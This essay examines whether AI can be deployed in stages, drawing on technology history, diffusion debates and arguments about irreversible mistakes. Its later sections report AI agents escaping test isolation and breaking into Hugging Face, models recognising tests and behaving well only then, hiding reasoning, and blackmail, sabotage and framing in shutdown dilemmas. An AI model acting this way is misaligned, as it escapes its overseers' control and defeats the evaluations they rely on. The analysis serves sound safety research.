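When a technology turns out well, people tend to remember it as well governed. Suppose companies introduce 20 technologies slowly and 20 quickly, and half of each group turn out well, so speed makes no difference. If historians write about careful governance only where a slow introduction ended well, readers will find ten slow successes and no slow failures.

Asbestos is one of the failures usually missing from the cases people recommend as models for AI. Manufacturers introduced it gradually, but Morone and Woodhouse note that persuasive evidence of its harm took even longer to accumulate than the twenty-five years needed for DDT.

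Their verdict that the United States had avoided catastrophe depends on what they counted and when. They looked only at the United States, so their verdict leaves out the 1984 leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people. They thought international action on the ozone layer improbable, but countries signed the Montreal Protocol the year before the book came out. They also believed the greenhouse effect would do no actual harm for at least half a century. Someone repeating their study today would probably be more worried about the climate and less worried about ozone.

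Writers on AI choose their examples selectively too. *Good governance as a response to discontents* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021) examined 49 policy documents on AI. Some cited the internet as an example of a technology that benefits everyone, leaving out surveillance and the people who lack access.

Most of the seven cases in the table are famous, several because they ended well, so they are not a random sample either. With only seven cases and eight features, we could probably find a feature that separates the successes from the failures even if none of the features mattered. A condition for success is more believable when we know how it works, as with feedback from dead bees, than when it only fits the pattern.

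### What waiting costs

The most general objection to slow deployment is that people suffer while they wait for something useful. Suppose a new heart drug would save 10,000 of the million patients who need it each year. A trial of 30,000 people instead of 3,000 might delay the drug by two years, and 20,000 patients would die without it in that time. If the larger trial found a fatal side effect in one patient in 10,000, it would prevent about 100 deaths, so the delay would lead to 200 times as many deaths as it prevented.

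But the regulator has options between allowing the drug for everyone and keeping it from everyone. It can approve the drug after the smaller trial, require the company to keep watching for harm, and withdraw it if necessary. This is still staged deployment, and it works because the harm stops soon after patients stop taking the drug. The objection is much weaker for something like mirror bacteria, which nobody could recall. How long to wait should therefore depend on both how likely the harm is and whether it could be reversed.

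Precautions also need some limit. Morone and Woodhouse describe an American law, the Delaney Clause, that banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, however small the amount. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, they found something suspect in virtually every food, and regulators rarely applied the rule. Morone and Woodhouse do not think better risk analysis can settle how safe is safe enough, because people disagree about how much they are willing to give up for safety.

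### Controlling things and controlling information

Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, shows how a government can accept the drawbacks of delay and gain little from it. Vermeer's RAND study, which suggested a model like Asilomar's for some kinds of AI, compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. He chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI.

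For about two decades, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Foreigners who badly wanted it could get it anyway, probably including those the government most wanted to stop. Meanwhile, American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals, and ordinary users got weaker protection. The government largely lifted the restrictions around 2000, but some technical standards kept a weak "export-grade" option, which contributed to flaws that researchers found as late as 2023 in radios used by emergency services.

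Vermeer's explanation is that encryption is mainly mathematics and software, which people can copy, whereas the other three technologies depend on physical things that governments can find and control. Nuclear technology needs uranium, the internet needs cables and computers, and genetic engineering needs cell cultures or human subjects. Even with nuclear weapons, governments relied less on secrecy than on controlling materials, tests and missiles.

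This distinction fits the seven cases well. Factories made it possible to control CFCs, and vehicles made it possible to control self-driving cars. But having something physical to control is not enough. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes. His work required human embryos and broke Chinese rules, and other researchers knew about it but did not stop him. Vermeer also classes genetic engineering as having no military use, which holds only because he treats biological weapons separately.

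AI has a physical part, the chips, and a non-physical part, the trained model. Vermeer thinks something like the nuclear inspectorate might suit AI if dangerous models need substantial resources and equipment that governments can monitor, and if countries agree that the danger is serious. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. But he warns that if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers, governments may have no effective physical control, and strict rules could fail as they did with encryption.

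## Whether AI is slow enough, or could be made so

Staged deployment works only if people can learn from one step before they take the next. Writers on AI disagree about how fast it is spreading now and whether that is slow enough for people to learn as they go. If it is spreading too fast, companies and governments could slow it down, as people have done with other technologies they had strong reasons to build.

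### Why AI might spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and cite self-driving cars as an example of slow diffusion.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides AI's path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Companies build products with it. People and firms decide to use the products. Finally, in the diffusion stage, use spreads widely and firms, habits and laws change to suit it. Faster invention does not automatically speed up the later stages, because a firm that buys a better model still has to work out what to do with it.

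Factory owners had this problem with electricity. The economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found that electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners learned by experiment to rearrange whole factories around production lines and to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

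Narayanan and Kapoor think diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as which defendants are likely to reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex tools can fail in ways that tests miss. For example, Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found.

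They also believe that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, not developing it, so they worry little about how fast laboratories improve their models. If they are right, dangerous uses of AI will arrive in stages even if nobody plans it that way.

### Bold adopters and unofficial use

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. The group thinks the pair looked at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital buys a sepsis tool only after long meetings, a contract and staff training, but a doctor can consult ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites one survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using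 AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such surveys mix risky uses with harmless ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% shows how much the results depend on the question asked. Neither figure measures how often a doctor changed a treatment because of what a chatbot wrote, which matters most for safety.

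*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of organisations that run critical infrastructure, provides better evidence of people bypassing institutions. Staff used AI tools their employers had not approved, partly because approval and budgeting took so long. One interviewee said that an organisation with five-year planning cycles was "not nimble enough" to use an emerging technology. Another expected to end staff members' personal subscriptions once the company had bought an approved tool.

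Relying on slow institutions to keep AI safe is a problem when their staff can use it privately before it is officially adopted. A hospital that tests a tool in one ward can record the results and use them to decide whether to extend the trial. But if it delays official use and fifty of its doctors use a chatbot privately, the hospital takes on much of the risk of early use and learns almost nothing from it.

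The two sides also disagree about what limits the speed of learning. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took two decades because developers could not safely put unreliable cars on the road to gather experience. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, so the obstacle is that today's software learns inefficiently, which could change. That may be right about learning to drive, but showing that a driver is safe is a separate task. A car that learned quickly would still have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, from its record alone, that it was as safe as a human driver.

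The AI Futures Project's case depends most on the AI companies. Their staff are skilled at using AI, few regulations restrict them, and they can use a new model as soon as it works. If AI makes their research much faster, they could have extremely capable models before most hospitals have approved the current ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI self-improvement would remove the outside obstacles to using AI, but they concede in a footnote that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

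The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts against the belief that risk comes mainly from deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible.

### Adoption by late 2026

The polling company Gallup regularly asks American employees how often they use AI at work. The figures below come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* for August 2025, his *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* for February 2026, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* for August 2026.

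| US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Every day | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Each side can find support in these numbers. Daily use of AI rose by only 6 percentage points in a year, but that was a 60% increase. Half of employees will use AI every day by about 2032 if use keeps rising by 6 points a year, or by early 2029 if it keeps growing by 60% a year. Either would be much faster than electricity spread through factories.

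People can use AI often without their organisations reorganising work around it. In May 2026, 65% of employees whose organisations had introduced AI told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. In November, Kemp (2026) reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most saw no change in how much they collaborated or how hard they had to think. Similarly, factory owners at first adopted electricity without changing the layout of their factories.

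Figures for companies are similar. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Large companies use AI more than small ones. According to Fortune, 35.3% of firms with more than 250 employees used it in the spring, against 21.5% of those with 20 to 49. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect from AI on operating profit, no higher a share than before.

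A technology can start slowly and still have a large effect later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who expect rapid diffusion also cite electricity, because its benefits were enormous even though they took decades to appear. By some measures, AI has so far spread faster than earlier technologies. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet around five. But a person can count as an adopter after a few minutes' use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

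The speed of adoption also differs greatly between kinds of work. AI coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Medical systems that match doctors' accuracy in research often need another three to five years of approval, training and installation to reach wide use. A programmer can usually test a piece of code and discard it if it fails, but a mistake by a medical system can harm a patient.

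Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger case about ordinary organisations, but these surveys provide little evidence about the AI Futures Project's main claim. If 10,000 people at AI companies handed nearly all their research to AI, they would make up about one in 16,000 American employees, so a Gallup survey of 23,000 people would include one or two of them.

### Attackers, resilience and nonproliferation

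Slow adoption by organisations gives little protection against people who want to do harm. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They therefore separate their argument about jobs, which depends on slow diffusion, from their argument about misuse, which depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

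"AI as Normal Technology" considers two broad responses to misuse. Nonproliferation tries to limit who can get powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open weights. Resilience tries to limit the damage that anyone can do with it. The paper favours resilience, mainly because AI has no chokepoint as hard to get around as enriched uranium. The methods for building models are well known and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need ever stricter controls to maintain nonproliferation. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat those controls, leaving a society that had relied on them with few other defences.

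Their examples of resilience come largely from computer security. When worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) began causing billions of dollars of damage, software companies repaired flaws faster, built safer browsers and paid people who reported weaknesses. Governments did not ration access to computers. Later, anyone could download tools that found flaws far faster than a human expert, but these tools helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems. Biological attacks require materials, equipment and practical skill, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers whether or not an attacker has used AI.

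Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience, because it needs money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is bad at organising.

The slow diffusion they describe makes their remedy harder to carry out. A school or hospital has to choose, buy and install better defences and train its staff to use them, which is the kind of change they expect to be slow. If an attacker can use a new model within a week and a hospital needs eighteen months to improve its security, slow diffusion helps the attacker. Restricting the model for six months would then close a third of the gap, and each month of restriction is more valuable when defenders are slower.

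In the 2025 essay, they also write that some of the policies they recommend, such as promoting open models and having several competing regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice is sensible for regulators, which a government can merge or abolish, but it suits open models less well because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

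### A century of progress in ten years

All this assumes that technology keeps changing at roughly its present speed. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

They start from the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that running a model of a given ability gets about 10 times cheaper each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. The number of AI researchers that companies could run would therefore grow by a factor of

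10 × 2.5 = 25 per year.

This matters little while AI can do only a small part of a researcher's job. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that within two decades, and perhaps much sooner, AI will contribute as much to research as all human researchers combined. After that, total research effort would grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

A century of progress in a decade takes more than ten times the usual effort, because easy discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for the need for physical experiments and equipment. In their conservative scenario, efficiency improves 2.5 times a year and computing power doubles, so effort grows by a factor of

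(2.5 × 2)¹⁰ ≈ 10 million.

That is a thousand times more than they think necessary.

To show what such a decade would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The first people land on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

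The history of the atomic bomb shows the effect on institutions. The United States bombed Hiroshima 6.6 years after chemists first split uranium. At ten times the speed, the interval is

6.6 years / 10 = 0.66 years,

or about eight months. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give around 200 days from the discovery to the first bomb test, but a tenth of the real interval is about 240.)

A tenfold speedup in technical work would cause trouble if people still needed as long as before to talk, sleep and vote, but not if diplomacy sped up equally. The United Nations debated the Baruch Plan for about six months, from June to December 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb 38 months after the debate began. If Soviet physicists and engineers had worked ten times faster while diplomats kept their usual pace, the test would have come in the fourth month of the debate and ended the American monopoly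 before the United Nations voted on the plan to give it up.

Institutions that learn from accidents would have the same difficulty. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were 132 days apart. If airlines had been flying ten times as many of these planes, the second crash might have come after about 13 days, in mid-November 2018. The FAA did not estimate the danger of further crashes until December. More flying would have produced evidence faster, but Boeing would still have needed months to rewrite and test its software.

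Some investigators can work quickly. METR published its account of the July 2026 break-in the following month. Getting many people to agree takes longer, and by December Congress had still not passed a law on the most advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to settle some questions in advance and to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using AI in their own work.

### Doubts about the compressed century

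Physical experiments could slow progress much more than MacAskill and Moorhouse allow. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, five for research and five for trials. If AI made the research instantaneous, the drug would still take five years, so development would be only twice as fast. In general, if people cannot shorten a fraction s of the time that some development takes, then

greatest possible speed-up = 1/s.

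Research can become ten times faster only if unavoidable waiting now takes up no more than a tenth of the total time. Adding AI researchers cannot speed it up past the limit set by that waiting, even if a company can run millions of them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, run many at once, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that progress is an average over many fields. The total might still amount to a century of progress if mathematics and computer science advanced rapidly while medicine and particle physics barely moved.

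The reply about averages is less helpful for someone asking whether institutions can keep up. That depends on how quickly particular dangerous abilities appear, which is hard to infer from an estimate for technology as a whole. A century of progress in pure mathematics would not give governments a hundred years' worth of new weapons to deal with. A few years' progress in designing viruses might be far more dangerous, although it would hardly change the average.

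The growth figures are also extrapolations. The price of running a model with a given score on a test of general knowledge fell 500-fold in less than three years, but this doesn't show that the price of making discoveries fell as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the tests they cite differ from the real world, and they think there is roughly an even chance that AI would improve its own software at an accelerating rate. Their conservative scenario doesn't depend on that acceleration, but it does depend on AI first matching human researchers.

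Still, their calculation leaves a thousandfold surplus, so their conclusion could hold even if their growth rate is quite wrong, provided experiments are not the bottleneck. They also assume that companies and governments will not agree to slow down.

### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. Many assumed it would take a worldwide ban, which nobody could enforce. She replied that there are many smaller ways to slow down, such as researchers avoiding the most dangerous projects, companies publishing less, and governments demanding more safety testing.

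She also pointed out that societies often delay or give up valuable technologies. For example, the FDA barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Few countries pursue human cloning, even without a worldwide agreement against it.

AI Impacts then studied three technologies that people largely resisted even though somebody had a strong incentive to use them. Richard Korzekwa summarised the work in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023).

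- **Vaccine challenge trials.** Researchers vaccinate volunteers and deliberately infect them, which can show quickly whether a vaccine works. During the Covid-19 pandemic, companies instead vaccinated tens of thousands of people and waited for some to catch the virus. British researchers infected their first volunteers in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.
- **Geoengineering.** Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet fairly cheaply. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled a test flight for a Harvard experiment after objections from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. The flight would have released no particles.
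- **Nuclear power.** Public opposition and stricter rules helped make reactors unattractive to the American utilities that had rushed to order them.

These cases show that people can hold back a useful technology without a global treaty, but not that they choose the right technologies to hold back. The ban on strep vaccine trials and the reluctance to run challenge trials may well have led to many avoidable deaths.

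*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, looks at technologies that states and companies abandoned or never built. Unbuilt technologies leave little trace, so people easily overestimate how often possible technologies get built. Nuclear engineering alone offers several examples. The United States worked on a nuclear-powered bomber from 1946 until President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. It also planned to dig a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosions, but dropped the idea after local people and scientists objected.

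The bomber is weak evidence of restraint because it was heavy and hard to shield, and long-range missiles would soon do its job better. Anyone using a list of unbuilt technologies has to separate those that people gave up because of the danger from those that were disappointing.

### If rivals continue

In AI Impacts' three cases, a country that held back lost little to countries that did not. France's reactors did not leave American utilities worse off, and a country that refused to run challenge trials could still buy the vaccine. AI companies and governments, by contrast, fear that if they hold back, a rival that keeps going will take their customers or gain a military advantage.

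Grace replies that a race makes sense only if winning is worth the danger. For example, suppose two companies are developing a powerful AI. The winner gains 100, and each company has an equal chance of winning if they go at the same speed. If one races while the other goes slowly, the one that races is sure to win. The chance of a disaster that hurts both is 5% if both race, 3% if only one does and 1% if neither does.

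| What the companies do | Average result for company A if a disaster costs it 1,000 | Average result for company A if a disaster costs it 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0 | −100 |
| Only A races | 70 | 10 |
| Only B races | −30 | −90 |
| Both go slowly | 40 | 20 |

If the harm from a disaster is 1,000, A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 0, although each would get 40 if both went slowly. They need an enforceable agreement to do that. If the harm is 3,000, each does better by going slowly, whatever the other does, so neither needs an agreement. The technology and the odds are the same in both columns, and only the size of the harm differs.

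Convincing rivals of the danger can therefore partly substitute for a treaty. But every serious competitor has to be convinced, since a company that expects the smaller loss will race anyway. OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic thought it did not need to do the same, which suggests that the leading companies do not yet agree about the danger.

### A legal speed limit

A regulator could also limit the speed of deployment directly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a technology that nobody can scale back once it has grown. People can learn about its dangers by using more of it, which is risky, or by waiting for research and side effects to appear, which delays its benefits.

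A small example shows why waiting can pay. Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 a year or a loss of 8 a year, for ten years. Introducing it immediately gives, on average,

½ × 100 − ½ × 80 = 10.

If waiting one year would reveal which kind it is, society could introduce it only if it is good, for an average of

½ × 90 = 45.

Waiting is much better, even though introducing the technology immediately would also be worthwhile on average. If the danger could be discovered only through use, waiting a year would reveal nothing, and a small trial would be better.

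Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who does not know what the company knows gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology may grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The company in their model gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. If such a company chooses to stay below the cap, it probably has bad news that the regulator lacks, and its caution protects society too. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the cap later. But the model leaves out the problem of rivals, because it has only one company and assumes the regulator can always enforce the cap.

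The draft SAFE AI Act, an American proposal, comes close to this idea. According to Transformer, it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In December 2026 it was still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

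Such a limit would need a measure of capability, and a single test can be misleading. A regulator might, for example, bar any new model from scoring more than 20 percentage points above its predecessor on a hacking test. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% against its predecessor's 33%, would have broken that rule, but Moonshot is a Chinese company and the draft is an American bill. A limit on American companies alone would slow the developers of the strongest models while their nearest foreign rivals, some months behind, caught up. To keep slowing AI after that, the United States would need China's agreement or some other way to restrain Chinese companies.

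Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. Eighteen months before Transformer described it, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.

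## Whether mistakes with AI can be undone

Slowing AI down would give people more time to learn from their mistakes. But trial and error also requires that people can survive the mistakes and that early trials resemble later use. Aviation met both conditions, since the industry survived every crash and kept its designs similar enough for lessons from one jet to apply to the next. It is much less clear that AI meets either condition.

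### A single try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would not survive their first serious mistake with superintelligence, meaning AI that thinks and plans far better than any human. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and Soares is its president.

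Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) argues that some mistakes with AI can't be undone. If AI keeps improving, some system will eventually be the first that could overpower humanity. If that system turns against people, they lose and can't build a corrected version. They must therefore learn how to control it from experiments with weaker systems, whose failures they can survive. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from those experiments, but he doesn't believe they will learn enough.

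He compares the problem to launching a space probe. NASA's Mars Observer cost $813 million. Its engineers had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. The probe left Earth in September 1992 and flew for 330 days, but NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded as the probe prepared to use its engine. Engineers had no way to test the valve on Earth through eleven months of weightlessness.

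A probe is safer if engineers can correct it after launch, but only while the means of correction works. In November 1982, after Viking 1 had operated on Mars for six years, engineers sent it a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates, and engineers never regained contact. A company can normally retrain an AI or switch it off, but an AI able to overpower people could prevent them from doing either.

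Space probes illustrate the difficulty better than the stakes, because NASA could try again after losing one. After it lost Mars Observer, it launched Mars Global Surveyor in 1996 with copies of most of the lost instruments, and that mission succeeded. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a mistake that leaves nobody able to try again. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that a hostile AI would necessarily win, because intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could tighten their security, cheap AI models could watch the more capable ones, and other AI systems might resist one that tried to take over. Yudkowsky replies that if such a plan fails, people still get no second try. That is true, but it doesn't show how likely failure is.

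An attempt whose failure can't be undone is much less worrying when earlier attempts were nearly identical. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of sending astronauts to the International Space Station in a capsule built exactly like ten others that returned safely. A failure could kill the crew, but the engineers have good reason to expect success. The danger is greatest when failure would be fatal and nothing similar has been tried before.

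### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), accepts that there will be a first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argued that earlier experiments can still be informative, because researchers can study many feared failures in advance, including an AI that behaves well only to deceive its developers. He also saw no reason for a drastic jump from weak to strong AI, since developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually increase.

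Kraus makes a similar objection to the book. The book's online supplement says that an AI people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus finds no clear reason to expect such a sharp division between the two.

Yudkowsky's essay argues that a capable AI's behaviour could change abruptly even if its abilities grow smoothly, because it might have no reason to rebel until it expects to win. Similarly, if you lend somebody ten dollars and get it back, you have learned little about whether to trust them with a billion, because the larger sum might be worth stealing.

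This is a good answer to Kraus, but it assumes an AI that is patient, hides its aims and judges its chances well. A less careful one would rebel too early and give people a warning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted while OpenAI could still stop them. There were earlier signs in May, when agents started breaking loose within OpenAI, according to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026).

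The remaining disagreement is about how much the lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied to Yudkowsky that each new level of ability brings some risk of a catastrophe people cannot recover from. He expects work on weaker AI to reduce that risk substantially, and thinks Yudkowsky doesn't address the best reasons for expecting this in his writing.

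A made-up example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose the first AI able to overpower people has a 10% chance of doing so, and nine more generations follow before somebody solves the problem permanently. If nothing people learn from one generation helps with the next, the risk stays at 10% each time and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If the first generation of dangerous AI systems has a 10% chance of causing a mistake that can't be undone, and people learn enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next, the total risk is only about 19%. The initial 10% also depends on what people learned from earlier systems that were too weak to be dangerous. Nobody knows how to measure these quantities, and Yudkowsky (2016) already worried that his disagreements with other researchers might not be testable before the critical stage.

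Christiano has since become less hopeful about learning from failure. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He thinks developers might apply the methods too poorly to prevent a takeover, even if they could work in principle. He also isn't confident that watching the methods fail will show anyone how to fix them. He thinks a model that tried to take over the US government might differ from the Hugging Face attackers only in being smarter.

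If so, the early failures do resemble the later ones, and people have already been warned but lack a remedy. In an interview that November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano expected current fixes to help for the next few generations of models, but thought no single existing approach had a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence.

Anthropic's experience that summer also shows that finding a fault is easier than removing it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Anthropic's models gained access to real computer systems during tests. It attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents were survivable and led to changes, as trial and error requires, but Anthropic had already described both faults in published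 reports on its models and had not managed to correct them.

### Flying low over sand

Jason Crawford's essay *If a technology may introduce catastrophic risks, how do you develop it?* draws on the work of the Wright brothers. They learned to control a glider before adding a motor, and they also made their crashes less dangerous. They sometimes flew a glider from the ground like a kite, with nobody on board. When they rode in it, they stayed low and flew over the soft sand at Kitty Hawk.

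The Wright brothers' rival Samuel Langley had more money and a head start, but he prioritized engine power over control, and his aircraft crashed into the water in its final test. The Wrights still could not make flying safe. In 1908, Orville crashed during a demonstration, severely injuring himself and killing his passenger, Thomas Selfridge.

Crawford points out that the Wrights at least knew what the danger was. Early X-ray technicians, unaware of any hazard, adjusted their machines with their bare hands, and many later needed amputations. He offers the brothers as a role model for managing risk but doesn't claim that developers in other fields, such as AI, can copy their exact method.

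AI developers test agents in isolated computer environments, where a mistake should do no outside harm, much as the Wrights tested their gliders over soft sand at Kitty Hawk. This works only if the isolation holds, and in July 2026 OpenAI's did not. Developers can also follow the Wrights' order of work by making sure they can correct a system before they give it more power.

But the Wrights had an advantage that AI developers may lack. Flying low made their trials safer but not much less informative, because air flows over a wing in much the same way at ten feet as at a thousand. An AI that can't do serious harm is also safer to test, but it may behave well because it is weak. If so, making a trial safer also makes it less informative about how the AI would act with more power.

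### When a machine can recognise a test

Software can make a machine behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, whereas a wing bends by the same amount under a given load whether the aircraft is carrying test engineers or passengers. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The pollution controls worked fully during the tests, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

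Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model could develop similar behaviour without anybody intending it. Developers reward a model for behaving well when they check, so a model that behaves well only when it expects a check earns the same reward as one that always behaves well. Christiano writes that AI systems can already detect when people are evaluating them, and that one whose only aim was to be used as widely as possible would look well behaved in every evaluation.

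Neel Nanda leads research at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's tests but had identified them as tests. The score alone therefore could not show whether the model would have behaved badly elsewhere.

More testing of the same kind does not help. Suppose a company believes a new model is probably sound but might have one of two faults, and then runs 500 tests without seeing any misbehaviour.

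| Condition of the model | Probability before testing | Probability after 500 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 98.8% |
| A fault that appears in one test in 100 | 9% | 0.06% |
| A fault that never appears when the model recognises a test | 1% | 1.1% |

The tests almost rule out the ordinary fault, but the hidden one becomes slightly more likely. To detect the hidden fault, the company needs tests that the model cannot recognise, or evidence from inside the model or from real use. Researchers in West Virginia exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. Watching an AI in real use could work the same way, provided its first bad act there is small enough for us to survive.

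Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check what the model is doing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team at Anthropic is therefore focusing more on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

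Even when an AI isn't hiding anything, the conditions it meets in use can differ from those in testing, as they did for Mars Observer. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a model trained to recognise ordinary forks. Recognising a new fork of similar design is a small step from that training, but recognising a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is a much larger one. The post also counts it as a large step to train a chatbot and hope its good behaviour carries over to running the world.

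### From one model to the next

Developers often change a model's training data, methods and size together, so they have less reason than aircraft makers to expect the next version to behave like the last. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

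Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They placed older Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Other dilemmas tempted the AI to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The researchers compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4.

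| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

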